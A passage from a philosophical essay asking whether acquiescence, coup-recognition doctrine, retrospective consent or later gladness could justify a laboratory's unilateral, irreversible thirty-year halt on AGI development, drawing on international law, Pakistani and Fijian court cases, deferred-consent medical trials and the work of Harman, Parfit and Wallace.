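Silence might still count against a particular government. Governments would know about the halt, and even one that could not undo it could send a protest. Suppose a government said nothing for twenty years, bought AI services from the laboratory and planned its budgets around the halt. A court that followed the Preah Vihear judgment could reasonably hold that this government had accepted the situation. Whether it had also accepted the laboratory's right to impose the halt would depend on what the laboratory had openly claimed. If the laboratory announced only that nobody could now build AGI, it would be stating a fact, which no government would need to protest. If it also claimed to be entitled to decide for everyone, silence would look more like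 an admission. Even then, it is hard to see how a foreign ministry could give up the complaint of the woman of forty by staying silent.

### Seized territory and the refusal to recognize it

States usually take territory by seizing it rather than by threatening its owner into handing it over. In *By fait accompli, not coercion*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2017) counted 112 seizures between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 cases in which a threat made a state give up territory. A seizure removes the chance to refuse that a demand would have given the owner, and leaves it only the choice of whether to fight.

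A count of territorial seizures includes both brief and lasting ones. Argentina lost the Falkland Islands ten weeks after seizing them in 1982, while Russia held Crimea for more than a decade after seizing it in 2014. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which introduces Altman's book *Taking Territory*, large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but states still seize small areas and then try to avoid war. They are betting that the owner will think the land isn't worth a war. An owner who decides not to fight has weighed the loss against the harm of a war, which is different from consenting to the loss.

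Other governments can refuse to treat a seizure of territory as lawful even if they do nothing to reverse it. After Japan occupied Manchuria, the US Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, told Japan and China in 1932 that the United States would not recognize changes brought about in violation of the 1928 treaty renouncing war. Most members of the League of Nations took the same position. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that states should recognize no territorial gain made by force. In 2014 it affirmed that Crimea belonged to Ukraine, by 100 votes to 11 with 58 abstentions. In 2022, 141 of its 193 members voted to deplore Russia's wider invasion and demand that Russia withdraw (O'Connell, 2025).

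Refusing to recognize an occupation rarely gets the territory back quickly. Japan, for example, kept Manchuria until its defeat in 1945. But refusing recognition stops the occupier from treating other governments' silence as acceptance, however long the occupation lasts. The United States never recognized the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. When they became independent again in 1991, they could present themselves as the same states as before, rather than as breakaway parts of the Soviet Union.

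Governments could treat the halt in the same way. They could not end it, but they could declare that the laboratory had no right to impose it. That would keep open claims for compensation, the prosecution of the laboratory's leaders and the question of who decides what happens after thirty years. Even a government relieved to see the race end could join the declaration, because it can welcome the result without accepting that the laboratory had the right to decide for everyone. The legal duty not to recognize conquests concerns land taken by force, and the laboratory takes no land, so governments would have to choose to extend the practice.

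### When a coup becomes lawful

The Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen's theory seems much more favourable to whoever succeeds. A parking fine is valid because a by-law authorizes it, the by-law is valid because a statute authorizes it, and the statute is valid because the legislature passed it under the constitution. *An Analysis of the Supreme Court of Pakistan's Application of Kelsen's Grundnorm* (Rasool, 2019) explains that for Kelsen this structure rests on a basic norm, or *Grundnorm*. The basic norm is, in effect, the assumption that people ought to follow the constitution. Kelsen thought that jurists make this assumption only about a legal order that is effective on the whole, meaning that people mostly obey it and officials mostly apply it. If rebels replace the constitution and people generally obey the new one, the new legal order is valid, but if the rebellion fails, the same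 acts are treason.

Pakistan's Supreme Court applied this idea in *State v Dosso* (1958). Three weeks before the judgment, President Iskander Mirza had annulled the constitution and imposed martial law. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir wrote that the essential condition was "the efficacy of the change", and did not ask whether anyone had agreed to it. General Ayub Khan, whom Mirza had put in charge of martial law, forced him out on the day of the judgment.

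Munir had turned a theory of what lawyers assume into a rule about whom judges should obey. Rasool argues that courts have interpreted Kelsen inconsistently and in ways that conflict with many clear explanations of his theory. In *Asma Jilani v Government of the Punjab* (1972), the Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* and called General Yahya Khan, who had taken power in 1969, a usurper. But Yahya had already fallen, so the judges risked much less than they would have while he ruled. When another general, Zia-ul-Haq, seized power in 1977, the Court upheld his martial law on the ground of necessity.

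The Privy Council, which heard final appeals from British colonies, was less willing to treat a successful seizure of power as lawful. In 1965 Ian Smith's white minority government in Southern Rhodesia declared independence from Britain without permission. In *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* (1968), the Privy Council held that this government was unlawful even though it had been in control for almost three years. Lord Reid reasoned that Britain was still trying to regain control and that nobody could predict whether it would succeed. The ruling therefore depended on whether a rival was still contesting control, not on what Rhodesians wanted. Smith remained in power for about nine more years.

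Later courts also considered whether the population had accepted the new government. In 1981 the Court of Appeal of the Seychelles upheld taxes that a government had imposed after a coup in 1977, because people had accepted that government. One judge thought fair elections were probably the best proof of acceptance, but he also counted obedience. The judges treated the government as lawful from its first day, so a taxpayer could not avoid the taxes by arguing that acceptance came later.

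Lesotho's High Court went further and held that even unwilling acquiescence would eventually be enough, though it might take longer to prove. It recognized a military government that took power in 1986, and noted that crowds had celebrated the coup. Soldiers overthrew that government four years later, and the country's courts recognized the next one too. In Grenada, by contrast, Judge Haynes held that obedience counts only if it comes from popular support, not fear. He wanted facts from which a court could infer this support, such as an election or a referendum.

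In *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001), Fiji's Court of Appeal built on Haynes's approach. In May 2000 armed men under George Speight had taken Fiji's prime minister and his cabinet hostage in Parliament. The military commander, Frank Bainimarama, took over to restore order, declared the 1997 constitution abolished, and later handed power to an interim civilian government. Chandrika Prasad, a farmer who had been forced from his home after the coup, asked the courts to declare that the constitution was still in force.

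The judges accepted that an emergency can justify temporary measures outside a constitution, but not removing it permanently. They therefore asked whether the coup had created a new legal order. They required the interim government to prove, to a high standard, that it was firmly in control and that the population had tacitly or expressly agreed. The table compares the evidence they considered with the evidence the laboratory could offer.

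| Evidence | How the Fiji court treated it | After the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Public services run normally | Little proof, since most people notice no difference | Little proof, for the same reason |
| The new rulers say that people accept them | Not enough without supporting facts | The laboratory's word would not be enough either |
| People obey | Counts only if they support the rulers and are not merely afraid | Nobody can build AGI, so nobody can disobey |
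| Time passes | Makes acceptance more likely | Thirty years is long, but nobody can end the halt sooner |
| People vote | Powerful evidence | Governments could hold referendums, but the laboratory has no elections |
| Rivals remain | The elected government was willing to return | Every government remains and could claim the right to decide |

The interim government's evidence came almost entirely from officials. Prasad's lawyers filed five volumes of statements, many from trade unions, religious groups and women's organizations, to show that people did not support the government. The government had also restricted protest. It had withdrawn a permit for a peace rally, and the public service had forbidden its employees to wear blue in support of a return to democracy. The court found no convincing evidence of real acquiescence after seven months, and declared that the constitution was still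 in force.

In *Landmark and Limitations*, Dziedzic (2019) finds it remarkable that the interim government let the court decide whether the government was legal. The government largely accepted the ruling, and a general election followed. But Bainimarama led another coup in 2006. When the Court of Appeal ruled against the resulting government in 2009, the president abolished the constitution the next day and dismissed the judges. The 2001 ruling therefore had an effect partly because the losing side was willing to obey it. The laboratory could not undo the halt even if it were just as willing to obey a court.

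Obedience would also be weaker evidence of acquiescence after the halt than after a coup. Fijians could have stopped paying taxes or ignored the government's decrees, so their compliance gave the judges at least some evidence. The halt would make AGI impossible to build, so the world would look the same whether a thousand engineers wanted to defy the laboratory and build one or none did. Kelsen's principle would not help the laboratory either, because he was concerned with whether people follow rules, and the halt would not give anyone a rule to follow.

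### Order and the next attempt

Courts recognize settled facts partly because people have to live with them. If everything an unlawful government did were void, the marriages it registered and the land sales it recorded would be too. Lord Reid also pointed out that many governments now universally recognized as lawful began in revolutions or coups, so an unlawful origin cannot count against a government forever. By the end of the halt, the woman's nephew would be thirty and might have chosen a career on the assumption that no AGI would replace him.

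Courts can protect people who relied on a usurper's acts without recognizing the usurper's authority. After the American Civil War, the US Supreme Court treated most of the rebel states' everyday acts as valid, including those governing marriages, contracts and inheritances. In the Rhodesian case, Lord Pearce proposed a similar rule, which the Fiji court adopted. Under this rule, a court may uphold acts needed for the ordinary running of the state if they do not impair citizens' rights under the lawful constitution or directly help the usurper. After the halt, a court could enforce a hospital's contract to use the laboratory's existing AI systems but refuse to let the laboratory charge the hospital for preventing extinction.

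The Rhodesian judge Fieldsend gave the main argument against recognition, which is that nothing encourages instability more than a revolutionary movement knowing that the courts will support it if it seizes power. He admitted that a judgment might not deter anyone. Pakistan's history supports his doubt, since Zia seized power five years after *Asma Jilani*. It also gives little reason to think that recognition brings stability, since Ayub removed Mirza on the same day that the Supreme Court upheld Mirza's coup.

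The expectation of acquiescence could do harm before anyone acted against AGI. If several laboratories were considering imposing a halt and expected governments to accept whichever attempt succeeded, each would have more reason to move first. A group might also learn from a successful halt that it could impose some other irreversible change, such as cooling the planet, and wait for the protests to die down.

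Refusing recognition would probably not deter a laboratory whose leaders sincerely expected everyone to die, because they would think survival was worth any penalty. It would do more to deter people who used the danger as a pretext for gaining power or money, since they would want others to accept their position afterwards. Governments therefore have good reason to protect the arrangements people make during a halt while denying that the laboratory had any right to impose it. They could announce this policy before anyone imposes a halt, whereas Stimson announced his only after Japan had occupied Manchuria.

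## Retrospective consent between individuals

After the halt, individuals may tell the laboratory that they agree with what it did, whatever their governments declare. Unlike hypothetical consent, this would be real agreement, and it would not have to be inferred from silence. But it would come too late to affect whether the laboratory acts. The delay hardly seems to matter in everyday life, where someone who borrows a ladder while the neighbour is out often hears afterwards that it was fine. Philosophers disagree about whether such approval is consent or something weaker. Most of their debate has been about paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good.

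### The parents' wager

In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who criticized hypothetical contracts) asked what entitles parents to restrict a child. He thought parents may and even must stop children from harming themselves, because children cannot yet make fully rational decisions. But he thought the child should eventually see that the parents were right, and that this places a moral limit on their power. He described parental paternalism as a wager on that later recognition, and called the idea "future-oriented consent".

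Gerald Dworkin used this idea to limit a power that parents already have. His argument does not show that other people gain this power by expecting a child's later thanks. A stranger would have no right to force a child to practise the piano, even if the child grew up to be a grateful pianist. For adults, he relied mainly on what fully rational people would accept as protection against their own weaknesses, which is a form of hypothetical consent.

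Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, made actual consent the foundation of a general test, which she thought both necessary and sufficient for paternalism to be justified. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes two ways of meeting it:

1. Before the interference, the person explicitly consents to it.
2. After the interference, the person explicitly consents to it, or is disposed to consent if someone asks or supplies a relevant piece of information.

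The last part of the second condition covers people who have not agreed to anything. If a man would approve of an interference once he learned that it had saved his life, but nobody tells him, his consent is still hypothetical. This would matter a great deal for the halt, because the laboratory could count as consenting everyone who would approve if they saw its evidence, even if it never showed them.

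### A right given up too late

Van De Veer objected that people who can give up a right still hold it until they do, so interfering with them before then violates the right. He found it "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could change this, and wondered whether it would require causes to work backwards in time. Similarly, a lender who cancels a debt in March frees the borrower from paying, but the borrower still owed the money in February.

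In a 1986 book he added that the person may die before consenting. Suppose someone interferes with a man, expecting him to consent next week, but a car kills him tomorrow. If the interference needed his later consent to be permissible, then its permissibility depended on whether the car hit him.

Gunderson (2008) raises a more practical objection in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*. Rights protect people by making certain acts wrong at the time, and they would offer little protection if everyone had to wait to see whether the victim later approved. He borrows the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff's example that an owner's later approval cannot turn a theft into a loan. He thinks that so-called subsequent consent is more like forgiveness or approval.

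### Consent as not minding

Chwang (2009) gives the fullest reply to these objections in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*. He argues that each objection applies equally to consent given beforehand. Since everyone accepts that prior consent can make an act permissible, he concludes that later consent can too.

Chwang begins by separating consent from gratitude. People can be glad of an act without consenting to it, like a patient who thanks a doctor for an unwanted transfusion. They also often consent to things they don't want, such as dinner at a friend's favourite restaurant instead of their own. Chwang takes consenting to mean not minding, in the sense of deciding not to press charges or demand compensation, so someone who has never thought about the matter has not consented. When a graduate student cited a draft of his and asked permission only afterwards, he had no wish for the citation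 but didn't mind it, and said so. He sees nothing mysterious about such retrospective consent, because a person can take the same attitude before or after an act.

Chwang's account avoids backwards causation by making consent very close to a decision not to sue. That decision settles what the actor owes from then on, but the example of the debt suggests that this can be separate from whether the act was permissible when the actor did it.

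Chwang thinks critics who raise the objection from chance judge prior consent by what the actor could reasonably expect, but later consent by the facts. Suppose a patient refuses an operation, but meddlers convince the surgeon that the patient agreed. If we judge by the facts, the surgeon acts wrongly through bad luck, so prior consent is subject to chance too. If we judge by reasonable expectations, the surgeon does nothing wrong, but neither does a bystander who holds someone back from an unsafe bridge, expecting him to consent later, even if lightning kills him before he can.

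The comparison is not quite fair. The surgeon is mistaken about something that has already happened and could have asked the patient, whereas nobody can check what a person will say next week. Chwang also admits that if expectations are what count, the authority to act comes, strictly speaking, from the justified expectation of consent and not from the consent itself. A laboratory that relied on this would have to predict people's answers, as it did with hypothetical consent.

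It would presumably predict that people will approve because it believes the halt will save their lives. Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, argues that the few coherent and morally forceful consent-based defences of paternalism ultimately depend on the good the interference does. He wants policymakers to weigh that good openly against the loss of liberty, without claiming that anyone consented.

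### Which routes to approval count

If later consent could justify an act, a mad scientist could justify doing anything to people by brainwashing them afterwards into consenting. Chwang first treats this as a case of someone changing their mind. People can waver before an act as well as after it, so any theory of consent must say which of their opinions counts most. An opinion from before the brainwashing clearly counts for more than one produced by it.

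That does not deal with children whom a cult brings up to approve of its restrictions, because they never held a different opinion. Chwang also cannot reject all approval that the people who interfered helped to produce, since ordinary parents teach their children the values by which the children later judge them. He concludes that consent must come about in the right way. A walker who learns that the bridge was unsafe and agrees that the bystander was right has used his own reason, whereas brainwashing bypasses it. Prior consent is also worthless if someone brainwashes a person into giving it. Chwang does not say which causal routes are legitimate, only that a theory of consent must eventually work this out.

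The halt would produce many cases between the walker's and the cult's. A teacher who approves after reading several independent investigations of the rival's AGI has been persuaded in much the same way as the walker. If she has seen only the evidence the laboratory chose to release, she has still used her own reason, but the party that wants her approval selected the material. The winner of a conflict has many such ways to shape how others later see it.

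### A nose the patient came to love

Sexual consent is the hardest case for Chwang. He considers a man who has sex with unwilling women because he expects them not to mind afterwards. Chwang first suggests that if a woman really did not mind, the man was arguably permitted to go ahead. Many readers will think this refutes the theory. He then grants that the man should not proceed, and explains this with a special rule that a refusal at the time outweighs consent given earlier or later.

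In *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, Sun (2025) mainly argues that people must always be able to withdraw consent to what others do to their bodies, but she also replies to Chwang. She imagines a man who needs surgery to restore the function of his broken nose and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does it anyway. The man loves his new nose, says he would have agreed if he had known how it would look, and does not press charges. Sun thinks the surgeon has still seriously wronged him. She draws on Elizabeth Harman's work on the fallacies in reasoning from what people will later be glad of.

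Chwang could reply that loving the nose is gratitude, which he never counted as consent. Sun's second version of the case is harder for him to answer. In it, the man wakes up upset, though not enough to press charges, and after a few years he no longer minds. He now has the attitude that Chwang calls consent, so the theory implies that the surgeon did nothing wrong. Sun finds this implausible, and she seems right, because the man was justified in his anger for years and all that changed was that it faded.

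To escape this, Chwang could extend his special rule from sex to surgery. Examples in *Fickle consent* (Dougherty 2013) suggest that he would have to extend it much further. In one, Bethany has allowed a visitor to cross her lawn, but withdraws permission because she wrongly believes that he took her garden gnome. The visitor can prove who the real thief is, and knows that she will later say it would have been fine to cross. Dougherty holds that it is still wrong for him to cross today. Dougherty is more concerned with why a refusal overrides earlier consent, and does not assume that consent after the event is possible. But if Dougherty is right about the lawn, expecting later consent cannot justify acting against a clear refusal, even when very little is at stake. It might still justify borrowing the ladder, because the neighbour was out and had never refused.

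*It's Good to be Autonomous* (Witmer-Rich 2011) helps explain why people disagree about retrospective consent. One theory, which Witmer-Rich takes from John Stuart Mill, is that consent matters because people are the best judges of their own interests. On that theory, later consent should often count for more than prior consent, just as someone's opinion of a film is worth more once they have seen it. Another theory, Joel Feinberg's, is that consent matters because people have a right to run their own lives. Later consent cannot help them do that, because it no longer influences what happens.

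British and American criminal law does not treat later consent as a defence. Witmer-Rich describes a rare exception from Georgia in 1908. A man had ridden someone else's mule without permission, and the owner let him choose between a whipping and paying for the animal. He paid, but the state prosecuted him anyway. The appeal court reversed his conviction because it saw the offence as a private wrong about property, not a crime against society. After the halt, a rival company could perhaps settle the loss of its equipment in this way. Causing deaths and taking a decision that belonged to everyone are much further from a private dispute over property.

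### Asking after emergency treatment

Some hospitals regularly ask for consent after the event when they test emergency treatments. A patient whose heart has stopped cannot discuss a trial, and treatment has to start within minutes. Doctors may therefore enrol the patient at once and ask the patient or a relative later, which they call deferred consent. Chwang hopes his theory could justify this practice.

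The European Union's 2014 clinical trials regulation allows researchers to enrol a patient without prior consent only if there is no time to ask the patient or a representative, and there are scientific grounds to expect that taking part could benefit the patient directly. The trial may add only minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment, and the researcher must know of no earlier objection by the patient. Afterwards, the researcher must promptly ask for consent to continue. Anyone who refuses can also object to the use of data already collected.

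Harron, Mok and colleagues (2016), in *CATheter Infections in CHildren*, used deferred consent to compare three kinds of catheter in British intensive care units. Doctors enrolled 1,358 children in emergencies, and the families of 984 of them, or 72 percent, later consented. The other 28 percent refused or never answered. The children had already received the catheters by then, so refusing could not undo the treatment.

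If enrolling a child were permissible only because the parents later consented, the doctors would have wronged every child whose parents refused. Few people would accept that. The emergency, the low added risk and an ethics committee's approval justified enrolling the children, and all three were in place before anyone knew what the parents would say. The parents' answers decided whether researchers could go on following the children and using their data, and for those purposes the consent came in time.

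Retrospective consent is particularly difficult when patients die. *Mortality after Fluid Bolus in African Children with Severe Infection* (Maitland, Kiguli and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial of whether giving fluids rapidly helped severely ill children, with 3,141 participants in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. When there was no time for full written consent, staff asked for spoken agreement first and written consent later. If the child died in between, the ethics committees waived the written consent. Within 48 hours, about 10.5 percent of the children who received rapid fluids had died, against 7.3 percent of those who did not. The researchers had not expected the treatment to be harmful. Judging such a trial by how many families later agreed would leave out many of the children it had harmed most.

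The laboratory's halt would fail nearly all the European conditions. It lasts thirty years and kills several thousand people, no independent committee approves it, and the laboratory knows that some of the people affected object. A later refusal would also have no effect. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, a bystander who stops someone at an unsafe bridge does nothing wrong, even if the person later condemns it, provided nobody knew beforehand that he would. But any further interference is wrong. If people condemned the halt after a year, the remaining twenty-nine years would be further interference, and the laboratory has made the halt irreversible.

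### Whose yes, and to what

The people who die in the disruption can never give retrospective consent. Chwang's reply about lightning does not apply to them, because in his example the death is an accident that the bystander did not cause. The laboratory knows that its own act will kill several thousand people, even though it cannot tell which ones and so might expect any particular person to survive and consent. The victims' families could accept compensation but could not consent to the deaths on the victims' behalf.

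The survivors also cannot consent for one another. The newborn nephew may decide at thirty that he does not mind what the laboratory did. He then gives up any complaint he had, but his aunt's complaint still stands, even if she has since died.

The nephew most resembles the children Gerald Dworkin had in mind, since he could neither agree nor refuse when the laboratory acted. But parents wager on a child's later agreement because they are already responsible for the child, and the laboratory has no such responsibility for the nephew. People born during the halt are a different case. Gunderson thinks it is confused to say that people who do not yet exist consent, or fail to consent, to what others do now. If that is right, their later approval is not consent, but the laboratory also does not wrong them merely by acting without their consent.

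Those who can answer may mean several things by a friendly reply, and the laboratory would be tempted to treat them all as consent.

| Response | What a survivor might say | Did the laboratory wrong them? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective consent, if it is possible | "I agree to what you did, and I have no complaint" | No, if Chwang is right |
| Forgiveness | "You had no right to do it, but I no longer resent you" | Yes |
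| Waiving compensation | "I don't want your money" | Perhaps |
| Excusing the actor | "It was wrong, but I can't blame you for believing what you did" | Yes |

Chwang suggests that retrospective consent might be forgiveness, because he doubts that one can forgive a brother for a betrayal and also sue him. But people do seem able to do both. A cyclist can forgive the driver who hit her and still claim compensation for her broken leg. More importantly, people can be forgiven only for doing something wrong, so if the laboratory asks for forgiveness, it has stopped claiming that people's later agreement made the halt permissible.

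Waiving compensation is even weaker evidence of retrospective consent. An engineer at a rival company might decline a payment because she is rich, or because taking it would feel like selling her approval. She could decline it and still campaign to have the laboratory's leaders prosecuted.

An excuse depends on what the leaders knew and how carefully they checked it, so it does not have to come from the people they harmed. Sun separates whether an act is permissible from whether the actor deserves blame, and thinks that someone who acts on invalid consent may be blameless if they had good reason to believe it was valid. The laboratory's leaders could not say they believed people had consented, but they could say they had strong evidence of a coming catastrophe and no time to ask. If that was true, a court might treat them leniently even if the rival's AGI turned out to be harmless, though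 the woman of forty could still demand compensation.

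## What later gladness shows about whether an act was right

Suppose that when the halt ends, nearly everyone is glad that the laboratory imposed it. Nobody has misled them, and they have thought about it carefully. Their gladness may not amount to consent, but it might be evidence that the laboratory did the right thing. People often use this sort of evidence when they decide what to do by imagining how they will feel about it later.

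### The paper, the baby and the teenager

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a film. She realized that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. This reasoning seems perfectly good. She uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whether or not one feels happy.

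She then imagines parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. A cochlear implant would let him understand speech and learn to talk. If his parents refuse it, he will probably become a happy deaf adult, with interests and friendships shaped by his deafness. They will love him as he is and will not wish he had become someone else, so they will be glad they refused. In another case, a fourteen-year-old girl wonders whether to have a child now. Her education would suffer, but she would love the child and never wish she had waited.

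Harman thinks that the girl should wait and the parents should choose the implant, even though their later gladness would be reasonable. She traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes two things:

1. She will reasonably prefer it in the future.
2. She will not be in a worse position then to know the facts or to judge what is valuable.

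Later gladness does not by itself show that an act was right, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves. A woman who had a child at fourteen can admit that waiting would have been better and still reasonably prefer that her child exists. Before she conceived, she did not yet love that child, so she had no such reason to conceive. Her preference changed because she gained an attachment, even if she learned nothing new. Beliefs are different because they always aim at the truth, which stays the same. Someone who knows that better evidence will convince her tomorrow that a bridge is unsafe should arguably believe it today.

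Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, denies that being deaf is worse than hearing, and thinks Stevie's parents might be right to refuse the implant, though not for this reason. Harman's case against the principle still holds, because the example of the girl does not depend on any view about deafness.

### Glad either way

If the girl waits and has a son in her twenties, she will love him too and be glad that she waited. Her predicted gladness therefore supports both having a child now and waiting. Harman holds that having a child at fourteen is still unreasonable. Choosing whatever would make someone gladdest can also favour the wrong choice. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. She would be passionately glad of the child if she had it, but only mildly glad to have been sensible if she did not.

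The halt raises the same problem. The table gives the likely attitude of most people alive thirty years later, depending on what the laboratory did and on whether a rival's AGI would have killed everyone.

| | A rival's AGI would have been deadly | A rival's AGI would have been safe |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory halts AGI | Glad of the halt | Mostly glad of the halt |
| The laboratory does nothing | Nobody is alive | Mostly glad there was no halt |

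The nephew who was a newborn in the halt example may, at thirty, have a career and a partner that he would not have had without the halt. He can reasonably prefer this life to one in which he would have become a very different person, even if the halt turns out to have been unnecessary. If there had been no halt and AGI had been safe, he would probably be just as attached to the longer and richer life he had then. Anyone who survived an unhalted race would also be glad it was not halted, whether the risk had been 1 percent or 50 percent, much as survivors of Russian roulette may be glad they played.

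Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a randomly chosen person would have a 90 percent chance of being glad of the halt if the danger was real, and an 85 percent chance if it was not. If the chance that the danger was real was estimated beforehand at 5 percent, learning that this person is glad raises it only to about 5.3 percent. Asking millions more people would help only if someone already knew both percentages precisely.

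### People who owe their existence to the halt

The nephew was alive when the laboratory acted, but billions of people will be born during the halt. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that a person would never have existed if their parents had conceived a child even a month earlier or later. Small events can therefore change who is born. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit gives the example of a 1974 British miners' strike, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. A worldwide halt would disturb daily life far more. If the nephew has a sister conceived two years into the halt, she probably owes her existence to it, whether or not there was any danger.

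If her life is worth living, the halt was not worse for her, even if it made the world poorer and achieved nothing. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem. In his example, a community uses up its resources instead of conserving them, and for centuries afterwards the quality of life is much lower than it would have been. But the people who live in those centuries would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources. Parfit still thinks the policy is bad, and that the objection to it is just as strong as if the same people had lived either way. He argues that if the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead.

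Parfit also describes a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. His mother was fourteen when he was born, and his early years were hard, but he was glad to be alive. If someone claimed that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could reply, "I waive this right". This would answer any complaint on his behalf, but it would not show that she was right not to wait, because she could have given another child a better start. Similarly, the sister's gladness doesn't show whether other people might have led better lives, and it doesn't remove the complaint of her aunt, who may have lost her best hope of a cure.

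In another of Parfit's examples, a fourteen-year-old knows she will soon become sterile, so she cannot have a child later. Her child gets the same poor start as the first girl's, but Parfit sees no objection to her choice if it harms nobody else, because she has no better alternative. The laboratory resembles her if a rival's AGI would have killed everyone, since nobody would have been born later. If the rival's AGI would have been safe, the laboratory is more like the first girl, who could have waited. The sister would be equally glad to be alive in either case.

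She also could not have consented beforehand, and nobody else could have consented for her. As Gunderson points out, a relative can decide for an unconscious patient based on values the patient once had, but nobody knows the values of someone who does not yet exist. Even a better memory, which might seem useful to everyone, could be unwelcome to a person with something they would rather forget. Gunderson adds that it would be absurd to refuse to prevent a devastating inherited disease because the future child had not consented. He would instead ask whether an act leaves later people able to reason and act morally. Preventing extinction clearly does well by that standard, whether or not anyone is glad of it.

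### Affirming a terrible past

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, takes the point about attachment much further. He argues that people who love someone are committed to affirming whatever had to happen for that person to exist, which means preferring that it not have been otherwise. If a woman's grandparents met in a refugee camp, her husband's love for her commits him to affirming the war that drove them there. Wallace concludes that, for all they know, people's attachments commit them to affirming atrocities, and he calls this a modest form of nihilism.

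He does not think this justifies the atrocities. In his view, an act can be wrong even if someone can no longer regret it. If a friend breaks a promise to drive you to the airport and the plane crashes, you can't wish the friend had kept the promise, but breaking it was still wrong. So even if everyone born during the halt had to affirm it, their affirmation would not be evidence that the laboratory was right to impose it.

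The philosopher Thomas Nagel, who reviewed Wallace's *The View from Here* in the London Review of Books, found this view extravagant. He suggested that affirmation has a "statute of limitations", so that people can take much of the past as given and confine their affirmation and regret to what came afterwards. If he is right, the sister can be glad to be alive without affirming the halt, and the laboratory cannot count her gladness even as approval.

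### The painter whose success might justify him

In "Moral Luck", Bernard Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his wife and children to paint in the South Seas without knowing whether he will become a great artist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* quotes Williams as writing that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself". Williams accepted that the painter's family need not accept this justification and would still have a bitter complaint. Wallace rejects even this limited justification. He thinks the painter should be deeply ambivalent about his choice, because the people he wronged still have claims against him. After the halt, the aunt and the families of the people who died in the disruption would be in a similar position to the painter's family.

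Williams's idea is also hard to apply to the laboratory in practice. People can see Gauguin's success in his paintings, but the laboratory succeeds only if it prevents a catastrophe, and after the halt no one can see whether there would have been one. Billions of people could be glad of the halt without anyone knowing whether it had prevented a catastrophe.

Salow, in *Partiality and Retrospective Justification*, separates two ways of approving of a past choice. In one example, Gauguin stakes his family's savings on a single roulette number and wins. He is glad he did it, but only because he now knows where the ball landed, and he should still feel guilty about the risk. In another, a couple adopts a boy, Alfred, because of his cute smile, although another boy needs them much more. Years later they approve of the choice because they now love Alfred, not because they have learned anything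 new. Salow thinks the couple still chose wrongly but should not feel remorse. He also thinks, more tentatively, that others should not blame them.

People who approve of the halt because a rival's AGI proved deadly are judging it by its outcome. They may be right that it turned out well, but the laboratory might have acted on poor evidence and been lucky. To judge the decision, they would have to ask what the laboratory knew when it acted.

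### Consulting every possible future

Howard considers people, especially parents, who decide for someone else and justify themselves by saying "you'll be glad I did it". She retells a story about an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Even if the father had predicted this gratitude, it would not have justified what he did. The son's approval may be what the political theorist Jon Elster calls an adaptive preference, one that has unconsciously adjusted to the few options left.

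Howard proposes predicting the person's attitude to each available option. On her view, a choice is justified if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. If the clown's father had not broken his son's legs, the son would reasonably have been glad of that too, without any suspicion that he was making the best of an injury. The comparison therefore favours not breaking them. It doesn't decide Stevie's case, because he would reasonably be glad either way, so his parents must decide on other grounds.

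If a rival's AGI would have been safe, most people would be glad with or without the halt, so Howard's test does not support the halt. Their gladness under the halt might also be adaptive, since people who cannot have AGI for thirty years may persuade themselves that they never wanted it.

If the rival's AGI would have killed everyone, people would be glad of the halt, but without it nobody would be alive to regret that it hadn't happened. Taken literally, Howard's test then fails to support the halt in the case where the reasons for it are strongest. A rule that simply minimized later complaints would be worse, because it would rank extinction, which leaves nobody to complain, above a halt that the aunt resents.

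Howard designed her proposal for parents and children, but one could try to extend it to extinction by counting the regret people feel as they die. A slow catastrophe would then count against doing nothing, while an instant one would not, which is absurd. Asking what the dead would have thought avoids this problem but brings back the difficulties of hypothetical consent. One could also hold that extinction is bad even if nobody minds it. Parfit tests that idea in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* by imagining that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that prevents them from having children, after which human history ends. He notes that some pessimists and some optimists would deny that this would be bad. A less disputed reason to prevent a deadly catastrophe is that people alive now do not want to be killed, which is true whether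 or not anyone survives to look back.

### When later approval is good evidence

Harman accepts some reasoning from future gladness. She would be glad to have worked on her paper because working was the better choice, so her gladness was a sign of what she should do. She thinks gladness is usually such a sign, unless it is unreasonable, is based on misleading evidence, or comes from love for someone or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Howard is stricter and thinks gladness alone is not even a weak reason, so anyone who appeals to it must show what else it indicates. Howard's standard suits the halt better, because love and that inability would affect almost everyone who grew up under it.

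Later approval is much better evidence when the people judging know more than people did at the time and the outcome has not shaped their values. Suppose, ten years into the halt, independent engineers study a rival's unfinished AGI and report that it would probably have escaped control. The aunt formed her values long before the halt and lost a great deal because of it. If she is still alive, reads the report and concludes that the laboratory was right, her approval is hard to explain by self-interest or attachment to her new life.

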